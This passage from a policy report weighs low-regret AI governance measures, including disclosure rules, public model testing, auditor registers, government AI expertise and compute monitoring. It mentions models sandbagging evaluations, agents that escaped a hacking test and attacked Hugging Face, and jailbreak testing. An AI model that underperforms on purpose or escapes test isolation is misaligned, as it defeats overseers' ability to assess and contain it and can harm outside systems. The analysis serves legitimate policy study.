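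In the fast scenario, a company might train a new generation of models within those 180 days. The wait would delay only the worker's remedy, though, and the worker could give the warning on the first day. It is uncertain how many people would, since someone who expects months without a job or a ruling may still keep quiet. A disclosure could also reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, which is partly why Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear, secure reporting channels.

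### What should remain voluntary

IFP wants Congress to require AI companies to disclose incident reports, the values they train their models to follow, and how they manage the risks of automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act would already require them to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but IFP thinks requiring them to disclose values needs new legislation.

IFP recommends only voluntary publication for the science of AI progress and general measures of capability. It sees this as a return to an older norm, citing OpenAI's detailed description of GPT-3's design and training in 2020. It thinks the commercial and military risks are manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general findings. But it makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched, which could be crucial to the US lead.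 A legal duty to publish would have to separate those breakthroughs from ordinary findings, and a mistake could not be undone once a rival had read the result. Information about risk management is less likely to help a competitor build a better model, and the public needs it to judge whether a company is being careful.

The weak point in this division is that IFP also leaves data on each company's progress in automating research to voluntary disclosure. IFP itself says this information is of "extraordinary public interest", and it would be one of the earliest signs of the fast scenario. A company that had just achieved a large acceleration would have strong reasons to hide it from competitors. Confidential reports to the government would avoid most of that problem. IFP accepts this approach for particularly sensitive information, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would use it for models that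 can greatly speed up AI research.

### Costs, readers and scenarios

The direct costs are modest for the companies that bear most of the duties. Under SB 53, developers can use the model reports they already publish, provided these contain the required information. Compliance still takes legal work, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to set up risk assessments, incident detection systems and procedures for keeping unredacted documents for five years.

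SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. Companies must describe and justify each redaction where they can, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to review it. A company could therefore also redact results that are only embarrassing.

The less visible drawback is that the documents can get worse. If a framework is legally binding, lawyers will want a say in its wording, and engineers may lose a frank working document. SB 53 is probably not the only cause of vaguer promises, because most of the changes Zhu traced were already weakening commitments before the law took effect. Still, a law that punishes broken promises without requiring strong ones does nothing to stop the trend.

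In the gradual scenario, researchers have time to compare companies' disclosures, customers can demand better terms, and legislators can correct a bad rule. In the fast scenario, the information has to reach someone who can act on it quickly, as with incident reports. Suppose, for illustration, that publication duties cost $20 million and bring no benefit if AI develops gradually, but yield a net $2 billion if it develops fast and officials respond. The duties are then worth having if the fast scenario is more than about 1% likely. If nobody in government acts on the documents and the net gain in the fast scenario falls to $20 million, the threshold rises to 50%.

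Outside readers can make up for some of this. AI has made it much cheaper to check long documents, as Zhu's study shows, and groups such as the Midas Project can publicise what they find. But outside readers cannot order a company to stop or to open its records, and a reader with the legal power to do so matters more as the time available gets shorter.

A government could also misuse these rules. Officials might punish a company they disliked by treating an unclear sentence as a misleading one, or they might press a company to change its published values. It would be harder for them to apply that pressure secretly if the law also required companies to publish every change to those values. The state laws may not last, since the Trump administration has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

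Requiring companies to publish a framework and follow it is a low-regret measure, but a weak one if they can fill the framework with vague promises and revise it without saying what changed. Requiring them to itemise changes and report test results would improve the measure in both scenarios and add little burden. Whistleblower protection is closer to no-regret, because it imposes little burden when companies behave well and can bring out information they would never have chosen to publish.

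## Evaluation and testing infrastructure

Disclosure rules let outsiders read what a developer found when it tested its own model. To check those findings, or to look for something the developer ignored, outsiders need their own tests, equipment and staff. Governments can pay for these directly, as the United States does with CAISI and Britain with UK AISI, or create a market for private testers by requiring audits.

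### What the money buys

The main purchases are:

- test sets, which are collections of tasks with a marking scheme and, ideally, a record of how well people do on them
- secure computing, where evaluators can run a model without letting it reach outside systems or letting thieves reach it
- trained evaluators, who know how to get a model's best work out of it and how to interpret the scores
- access agreements, which settle which models evaluators may test, how early, and what they may publish
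- standards for auditors, covering their qualifications and their independence from the companies they examine

A test costs more when the evidence has to be stronger. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how companies usually look for dangerous abilities. The cheapest method compares a new model with an older one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the developer infers that it adds no biological danger.

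If the new model scores higher, evaluators can test for "bottlenecks", the missing skills that stop most people from doing serious harm. Experts might think, for example, that novices fail to make biological weapons because they can't do the laboratory work, so evaluators check whether the model can guide a novice through it. This method works only if the experts have picked the right bottleneck. A threat simulation avoids that assumption. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often the helped group succeeds. Threat simulations give the strongest evidence of the three methods but take the most time and expert labour.

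### The claim of double use

Supporters of public testing argue that the same infrastructure can be used to check products that a hospital or ministry wants to buy and to test new models for dangerous abilities. If so, the money is well spent whether or not the dangers are real. IFP similarly argues that a better-equipped CAISI would help the government understand and reduce many kinds of AI risk even if nobody ever fully automates AI research.

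Narayanan and Kapoor want better measurement for a different reason. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they observe that people disagree even about present facts, such as how fast AI is spreading, and that prediction is misdirected effort until measurement improves. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard began as a better way to run benchmarks on AI agents. They planned to turn it into an early-warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform a given field.

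Governments also have ordinary reasons to test AI, because they buy a lot of it. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), California has launched an AI assistant for residents, given agencies access to Anthropic's Claude tools and begun testing its own assistant for state employees. The state also requires companies seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content.

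But testing a purchase and testing for danger are different jobs. Suppose a hospital wants a system that summarises patients' records. Its evaluators need a sample of past records, doctors to mark the summaries, and a count of how often the system omits an allergy. Evaluators who want to know whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen need virologists, a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions, and a way to keep both the questions and the answers secret. The overlap varies from one purchase to another:

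| Purchase | Checking the hospital's product | Looking for dangerous abilities | What both can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Tasks drawn from the hospital's own records | Tasks on weapons, hacking and evading control | General tests of reasoning and of agents |
| Software for running tests | Repeats each task with varied wording and logs the results | Does the same | Nearly all of it |
| Secure computing | Protects patients' data | Contains the model and protects its weights | Ordinary secure servers, but not the strictest isolation |
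| Trained evaluators | Test designers and doctors | Test designers, biologists and security specialists | The test designers |
| Access agreements | Cover the version on sale | Cover unreleased models with safeguards removed | Very little |
| Standards for auditors | Independence and knowledge of medical rules | Independence and the handling of secrets | Rules on independence and record-keeping |

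The double-use claim is therefore true of the software, the general tests and the core skills, but mostly not of access agreements or the specialised test sets, which are useful only if severe risks are real.

The claim also needs care when applied to staff. A hospital and a safety team can run the same software on the same day, but an evaluator who spends March on a hospital's records can't spend it on a new model. Training more evaluators helps with both jobs, but if a small existing team is given both, some of the work has to wait.

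### What current tests can show

METR measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

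The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could become anything from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time too. A legal duty that began at a particular time horizon would therefore depend on the less certain of the two measurements.

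Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate, because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days attempting them. When METR (2026) revised its test set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

Work without a checkable answer is harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its own researchers scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the move towards such open-ended tests. The result suggests that AI can't yet relieve the shortage of people who design good evaluations, which matters for anyone planning a testing budget.

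A model's score can also change with the wording of the questions and with the software that presents the tasks and gives the model tools. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers it good practice to prompt models in the same way when comparing them, and to repeat tests with varied wording.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test with the standard set-up and 90% with one adapted to the model. Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone looking for dangerous abilities wants to know the most a model can do, because a determined attacker would adapt the set-up too. A hospital wants to know how the model will perform in the software it is going to buy, which may be worse than either set-up. So the two evaluators may have to run the same test differently.

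The research group Epoch AI found a gap between how models perform on benchmarks and on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and had people grade the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

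Some of the reasons are well understood. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the exercise, explains that researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones, not with people, and favour tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. Averaging can also hide a model's weakness in one area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, beat Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. A ministry that chose a model for software work by its overall score would have bought the weaker one.

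These gaps show that buyers can't rely on published rankings, which is a good argument for public testing in the gradual scenario. They also matter for forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolation, not METR's direct measurements, but forecasters often rely on such extrapolations.

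Public tests can also underestimate progress, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. In August, IFP noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a recent acceleration, while Epoch's independent ones showed none. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The internal models rule out that interpretation. Evaluators who can test only released models may therefore overestimate how useful AI is at work and underestimate how fast it is advancing inside the companies.

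### Audit laws and the shortage of auditors

Auditors check whether a company is doing what it should, while evaluators test its models. Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. California has started by setting rules for the auditors themselves. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor's office describes them as the first standards of their kind in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

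The register doesn't have to exist until 1 January 2029, a year after audits begin in Illinois. From that date, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The audit therefore checks for compliance rather than danger. Since SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had fully followed a weak safety framework.

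The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had settled, which could leave companies with inconsistent rules. OpenAI supported the bills, but Lehane writes that the company would prefer federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. Federal rules have some merit on cost, because a developer that sells the same model in every state gains little from being audited against several slightly different standards.

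A bigger difficulty is the shortage of auditors. Brundage argues there are too few qualified people to audit hundreds of AI companies rigorously for every kind of risk. He would audit only the top few dozen companies, or perhaps fewer, for a narrow set of the worst risks. He accepts that the 70th most capable company might also be dangerous within a year or so, but doubts auditors will bring even the seventh up to standard in time. He also thinks earlier legal requirements could have prevented the shortage by creating demand and giving the profession time to grow.

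Brundage's advice undercuts part of the double-use argument. If the few good auditors should concentrate on the worst risks at the leading companies, they will have no time to help a hospital decide what to buy. The gradual scenario calls for the opposite policy, with many auditors of ordinary competence checking thousands of products for bias, reliability and privacy. One profession could eventually do both, but in 2026 a government has to choose which kind of auditing to staff first.

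Registration could make the shortage worse in the short run, since it bars anyone who has not yet qualified. It also gives officials some power over who may criticise a company, which a government could abuse by turning away auditors who were too strict or too independent. The narrow definition of a covered audit limits the damage, because a research group that tests a public model on its own initiative is not assessing a company's compliance systems and could probably carry on without registering.

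### What a government might regret

A test can create false confidence. Suppose that one new model in ten has a certain dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 930 would pass, and 30 of those would be dangerous. A pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 3%, which is useful but far from proof of safety. Now suppose that some models deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging, so the test catches only 20% of the dangerous ones. Of the 980 models that pass, 80 would be dangerous, or about 8%. A minister who relaxed other safeguards because a model passed this test would be worse off than with no test at all.

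Evaluators should report a pass as a failure to find a dangerous ability, and describe how hard they looked. They can estimate a test's detection rate by running it on models known to have that ability. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends checking whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or only a refusal to answer. These steps won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, so a government should not let a pass replace incident reporting or monitoring after release.

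Tests can also arrive too late. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements of a new model or lead it to skip the model entirely. If a set of tasks takes nine months to build, then at the current doubling rate, models will be able to handle tasks more than five times as long by the time the set is finished. More money would help with the backlog, so the delays are as much a reason to fund testing as a reason not to. Evaluators can also save time by running quick automated tests during training and reserving the slow ones for models that come close to a threshold. But money can't make a careful trial with human volunteers much faster, and in the fast scenario developers would already have replaced some models by the time the results came out.

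A third possible regret is paying for evaluators who see only what developers choose to show them. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best recent example, because the access was unusually generous. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the access covered training data on several stages of development, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against the strongest evidence.

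A good agreement can reduce the problem but not solve it. METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A government can go further because it can read secret material without publishing it. Mowshowitz urges Congress to obtain the full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. IFP prefers cooperation and would let CAISI place staff inside frontier developers. That would provide earlier and fuller information, but officials who depend on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. They would have less reason to hesitate if the government also had a legal right of access to use if cooperation failed.

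Finally, testing can itself cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. Any public body that runs similar tests takes on the same risk, and an escape from a government laboratory would be particularly embarrassing. Lehane writes that OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its frontier research and expanded its monitoring of models that use tools during evaluations. Isolation makes a test less realistic, since testers can't see how a model would behave on the internet if it has no access, and building a convincing imitation of the internet takes time and money. Public bodies therefore have reason to buy secure computing before commissioning ambitious tests, and to accept some loss of realism until it is ready.

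### Applying the test

A public testing centre could check AI products for government buyers and, by agreement with developers, examine new frontier models for dangerous abilities. In the gradual scenario, if officials behave well, the centre helps hospitals and ministries avoid bad purchases and gives them evidence they can use to demand better products. In the fast scenario, it can warn the government about dangerous models if it has access to unreleased ones and someone can act on its findings.

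An abusive government could fail the products of companies that had criticised it, or use the centre's hacking tests to prepare its own attacks. IFP's proposal that CAISI organise a group of outside evaluators would make the first abuse harder, because other people could dispute the result. Secret tests are more open to abuse, and tests for severe risks need secrecy the most.

A government could close the centre fairly easily and move the staff to other work, but it could not undo a leak of the centre's test questions about weapons. There is therefore a case for keeping those test sets small and separate from the rest.

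Clark's distinction between building up outside evaluators and requiring tests before release also applies here. In the fast scenario, a testing requirement might do much more good than a voluntary centre, so choosing the centre instead can lead to high regret even though it is better than doing nothing. But a government without evaluators couldn't enforce a testing requirement if it later decided it needed one.

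The verdict differs between the parts of the centre, as some invented figures show. Suppose the centre costs $100 million a year, with $60 million of that going to software, general tests, ordinary secure servers and evaluators who check products. If better purchasing saves public bodies $75 million, the $60 million pays for itself even if there turn out to be no severe risks. It would then meet both the IPCC's strict standard for a no-regret measure and the looser one common in AI policy.

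The other $40 million pays for specialised test sets, strict isolation, cleared experts and access to unreleased models. Suppose this spending prevents $1 billion of harm if severe risks are real and brings no benefit if they are not. It is then worth funding if the chance that they are real is above 4%. If weak tests or slow officials mean that it prevents only $100 million of harm, the threshold rises to 40%, and people with different views of AI will disagree about whether to pay. If a pass leads officials to drop working safeguards, the spending could do net harm however likely severe risks are.

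This threshold concerns how likely severe risks are, not how fast AI develops. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if AI took decades to change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take that long, and they also count terrorism among the risks. So someone confident of the gradual scenario could consistently support the specialised tests for weapons. The case for testing whether models can automate AI research depends much more on taking the fast scenario seriously.

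## Technical expertise in government

Incident reports, safety frameworks and test results help a government only if it employs people who understand them. Most no-regret lists therefore include technical expertise in government, or "state capacity". These experts need secure facilities, legal authority to obtain information, and access to the people who make decisions.

Good staff are hard to recruit because testing a frontier model takes much the same skills as building one. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, compares salaries. The best-paid post in the 2025 budget request for the US government's evaluation programme was listed at $164,000 a year, while OpenAI's evaluation team offered $200,000–370,000 plus shares in the company.

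Legal authority matters because companies can stop cooperating. In late 2025 the US government still relied largely on voluntary agreements for early access to models. Egan and colleagues mention a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, for fear of liability and regulation.

Secure facilities let officials with security clearances check a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons, which most private testers cannot do. IFP considers access to decision-makers more important than the number of staff, and it wants CAISI to have direct contact with a senior White House official or cabinet member.

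### Budgets and staff

| Body | Current funding | Plans and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10–11 million a year | White House request: $28 million. CNAS proposal: $59.2 million. IFP proposal: at least $84 million and 184 staff |
| UK AISI | £60 million (about $80 million) a year | The same until 2030, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| EU AI Office | About $54 million to begin operations | More than 100 experts by November 2025 |

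Congress gave CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a letter from House members (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). NIST officials put the figure at $11 million. The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding to $28 million for 2027 while cutting NIST's total budget by more than a quarter (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science official, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

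UK AISI's parent department allotted it £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify a period. If the institute spent it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year, or about $134 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

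In July, Bullock (2026) put UK AISI's funding at ten times that of its US counterpart. The official figures give a ratio of about seven or eight, though the new British money could take it above ten. If Congress grants the full $28 million, the ratio would fall to about five even with the new British money. The EU's $54 million was start-up funding, so it can't be compared directly with the annual budgets.

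IFP's $84 million proposal comes to about $457,000 per staff member, which would have to cover computing and outside contracts as well as salaries. IFP calls its figures a minimum. Even so, the total is less than 0.1% of the $109 billion that Egan and colleagues say private investors put into American AI in 2024.

CAISI has had unstable leadership as well as too little money. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. The administration has also renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most proposals still use the old name. A larger budget will not keep good staff if they expect their leaders and instructions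 to change every few months.

### The case for starting early

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build expertise before they know whether they will need it. Their argument has three premises.

The first premise is that governments will have to act on AI at some point. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone, even among strong supporters of free markets, thinks private citizens should be able to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, some regulation is inevitable. This argument assumes that AI will become extremely powerful, but a weaker version of the premise is already true. In September 2026, President Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they do, but checking would require technical staff.

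The second premise is that expertise takes years to build, because a government has to recruit scarce people, set up secure testing and write workable legal powers. The recent record supports this, though "years" may mean only two or so. CAISI's predecessor opened in November 2023, and by September 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that CAISI and UK AISI had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Even two years is a long time in AI, because at the doubling rate METR measured in November 2026, the tasks that models can complete would become about a hundred times longer.

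The third premise is that unprepared governments regulate badly. Winter and Bullock expect a government that suddenly recognises a danger to adopt rules that are too harsh, or that harm the industry without protecting the public. IFP has a similar concern and gives broad bans on new data centres as an example. Egan and colleagues cite the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. They think a government that had followed it would have given up major breakthroughs because of speculative fears.

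This premise has the weakest support, because experts can also regulate badly. Winter and Bullock's own example of a failed rule is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made obsolete. Congress passed that law while it still had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment. Experts can make a bad rule less likely, but they can't tell legislators what engineers will invent next. Their main advantage may be that they notice sooner when a rule has stopped working.

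If all three premises hold, the argument is strongest when transformative AI is a few years away. If it arrived next year, a hiring programme begun today would add little expertise in time. If it were forty years away, there would be no hurry, and many of today's recruits would have retired by then. A government that doesn't know which forecast is right still has a good reason to start now, because it would risk a modest sum to avoid the serious harm that hiring too late could cause.

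### What the staff would do

Egan and colleagues describe three capacities the US government needs. The first is situational awareness, which means detecting new AI abilities and understanding their risks. To improve it, they propose protecting whistleblowers and making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks.

Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly. Officials would write plans for particular dangers, and a working group led from the White House would coordinate agencies and report regularly to Congress. Incident response means containing the damage when something goes wrong. Officials and companies would rehearse emergencies together and review each real incident for lessons.

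The three support each other, and a government with only one of them can still fail. California, for example, responded slowly to the Hugging Face attack. More evaluators would not have shortened the delay much, but plans written beforehand might have.

In the gradual scenario, the same staff would have plenty of ordinary work. In September 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more expensive than leading American ones, more vulnerable to certain attacks and more likely to promote Chinese Communist Party narratives. A government department choosing software could use the findings on price and security even if AI never improved again. IFP wants CAISI to advise the agencies responsible for public health, cybersecurity and finance, which know their own fields but can't each maintain a team of frontier AI specialists. The British package includes £10 million a year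 to study how AI will change jobs, and that work matters most if the change is slow enough for policy to influence it.

Winter and Bullock concede that their package would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, which seems too pessimistic about the staff. A specialist in testing AI for biological weapons risks might have little to do, but someone who can tell whether a chatbot sold to schools works as advertised would still be useful.

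### Who controls the experts

Technical expertise in government is available to whoever holds power, and a government that intends to abuse AI, or to punish companies that resist it, will do so more effectively if it understands the technology. Better forecasts of AI progress would not resolve this objection, because it concerns politics.

Libertarians worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock compares this to giving the government a hammer and promising that agencies "will not start hallucinating nails". He admits he can't guarantee that nobody will abuse new powers, but he replies that companies also benefit from a competent government, because the public may one day demand regulation whether or not anyone in government knows how to write it. This is a reasonable answer to companies that fear clumsy rules, but it doesn't address the fear of hostile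 officials.

President Trump rescinded his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI in the first week of his term. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule, connected to that order, requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although some conservatives disputed the rule's legal basis. The department abandoned the rule anyway. A new president can therefore discard even a widely accepted measure that is easy to comply with if it depends on an executive order.

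The other event involved the misuse of power. The Department of War tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military contracts. According to Asterisk, this was retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The Anthropic case is strong evidence that a government may use its powers against an AI company for political reasons. It is weaker evidence against hiring experts, because the department needed no knowledge of AI to threaten a supplier. Experts might have made the threat more effective by finding a technical pretext. They might also have made the threat harder to carry out, if they had been free to say publicly that the company's models posed no such risk.

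Whether CAISI's experts have that freedom is now in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. According to ABC News, CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Critics fear officials could now alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

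This plan would give CAISI a direct line much like the one IFP recommended two months earlier. But IFP also wanted CAISI to have autonomy, and argued that no government could manage rapid AI progress without an institution that both parties, the public and other countries trusted. Being closer to a president lets experts warn him faster, but it also makes it easier for him to silence them.

The two aims can be combined to some extent. In September the British government also made UK AISI's vice-chair a security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister and listed the letter on their website (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Experts who can both advise ministers and address the public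 are harder to ignore. But UK AISI is part of a government department, so it too depends on ministers' goodwill.

### Spreading expertise beyond the president

The Asterisk essay proposes designing AI policy for "graceful degradation", an engineering term for a system's ability to keep working after some of its parts fail, as an aircraft can still land after losing an engine. The part that might fail here is the executive branch, so the essay recommends placing expertise in Congress and the states as well, and establishing it in statute so that a new president couldn't abolish it unilaterally.

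The precedent in Congress is the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators nonpartisan advice from 1972 until they defunded it in 1995. Members now depend heavily on lobbyists, the executive branch and a small group of outside experts. A revived office could advise them on the abilities of new AI models, emerging risks and standards for government purchases. The idea has some support in both parties. In 2023, a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a bill to revive the office.

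The proposal for the states is more ambitious. State attorneys general handle much of the legal enforcement against AI companies, but most have no staff who can examine a model. Congress would pay for a network of technical advisers at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whom state officials and courts could consult on equal terms. According to the essay, this would probably require a Democratic president and a Democratic majority in at least one chamber of Congress, because Republicans tend to distrust measures that help regulators bring more lawsuits.

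A network based at the FTC may also be less independent than intended. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president can remove FTC members at will. A hostile president could therefore replace the people running the network, even if the law required them to treat every state alike.

Statutes give limited protection too. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, then closed it by cutting off its funding. A law that establishes an office doesn't guarantee that anyone will fund it, lead it well or publish its work. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June that would put CAISI into law. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but protecting its independence would take further provisions, such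 as a requirement that CAISI publish its unclassified findings and send the rest to Congress.

The essay acknowledges that its approach would slow things down. Shared authority can obstruct a good administration as well as a bad one, and some state experiments will be unwise. It argues that these drawbacks are acceptable because decentralised power is safer while AI is still spreading.

Experts are also scarce. Fifty states can't each hire a team that understands frontier models, and Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments could store detailed reports from developers securely. They would have developers send those reports to a federal agency and leave the states with transparency laws. The two proposals could work together if the most sensitive tests stayed in one place and several institutions had the right to see the results. Even a small congressional staff that couldn't repeat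 CAISI's experiments could then ask why CAISI has stopped publishing them.

### Applying the test

Suppose a government is deciding whether to hire a large team of AI experts. These invented figures show the value of the team over several years, compared with not hiring it:

| | Government uses the team well | Government abuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual scenario** | +$50 million | −$150 million |
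| **Fast scenario** | +$5 billion | −$5 billion |

The right-hand column should include only the harm that the experts add. If an official would have bullied a company without technical advice, that bullying doesn't count against the measure.

Let q be the chance that the government abuses the team. If G is the average gain from good use across the two scenarios, and B is the average harm from abuse, hiring the team is worthwhile if q is below G / (G + B). For someone who thinks the fast scenario is 10% likely, G is $545 million and B is $635 million, so the limit is about 46%. At 50% likely, the limit is about 50%. Two people with very different forecasts should therefore give nearly the same answer, though they may still disagree if they have different opinions of the government.

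This result depends on powerful AI increasing the harm from abuse as much as the benefits of good use. That seems plausible, since a government could do far more damage with the most advanced AI than with a chatbot. If the harm from abuse stayed small however powerful AI became, forecasts would matter more.

The institution's design can also change the answer. Suppose the government divides the expertise among several bodies, as Asterisk recommends. In the fast scenario, this reduces the harm from abuse to $1 billion, but slower action also reduces the benefit of good use to $4 billion.

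| Design | Limit on q if the fast scenario is 10% likely | Limit on q if it is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| One team under the president | 46% | 50% |
| Several bodies protected by statute | 65% | 78% |

On these figures, someone who put the chance of abuse at 60% would reject the single team and accept the divided one, whatever their forecast. Someone sure the government would behave well would prefer the single team, because it acts faster.

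A government can easily disband a team of experts, which limits the regret if the team proves unnecessary but also lets leaders remove it if it proves inconvenient to them. Hiring experts who advise and publish but cannot punish anyone is close to a no-regret measure, since they cost little and give a bad government few new tools. Compulsory access to companies' secrets would make them much more useful in the fast scenario, but a planner should test that power separately and consider who might hold it after the next election.

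## Compute reporting and monitoring

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and a government can count chips more easily than it can judge what a model might do. Several proposals would therefore have governments track computing power, or "compute". These proposals are four measures that produce different information, though people often discuss them as a single policy.

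| Measure | What the government learns | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by training compute | Which models took more than a set number of operations to train | The developer |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who is renting large amounts of computing power | The cloud provider |
| Chip tracking | Where advanced chips are | The chip's exporter or owner, or the chip itself |
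| Technical verification | What a data centre's chips are doing | Auditors or monitoring equipment |

A government can have one kind of information and still lack the others. For example, it might use a tracking system to confirm that a thousand chips are still in the Malaysian data centre that bought them, without learning that a Chinese company rents them all or that the company is using them to train a model.

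### The original case for thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. US rules mostly set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. That figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, and California and New York later adopted it.

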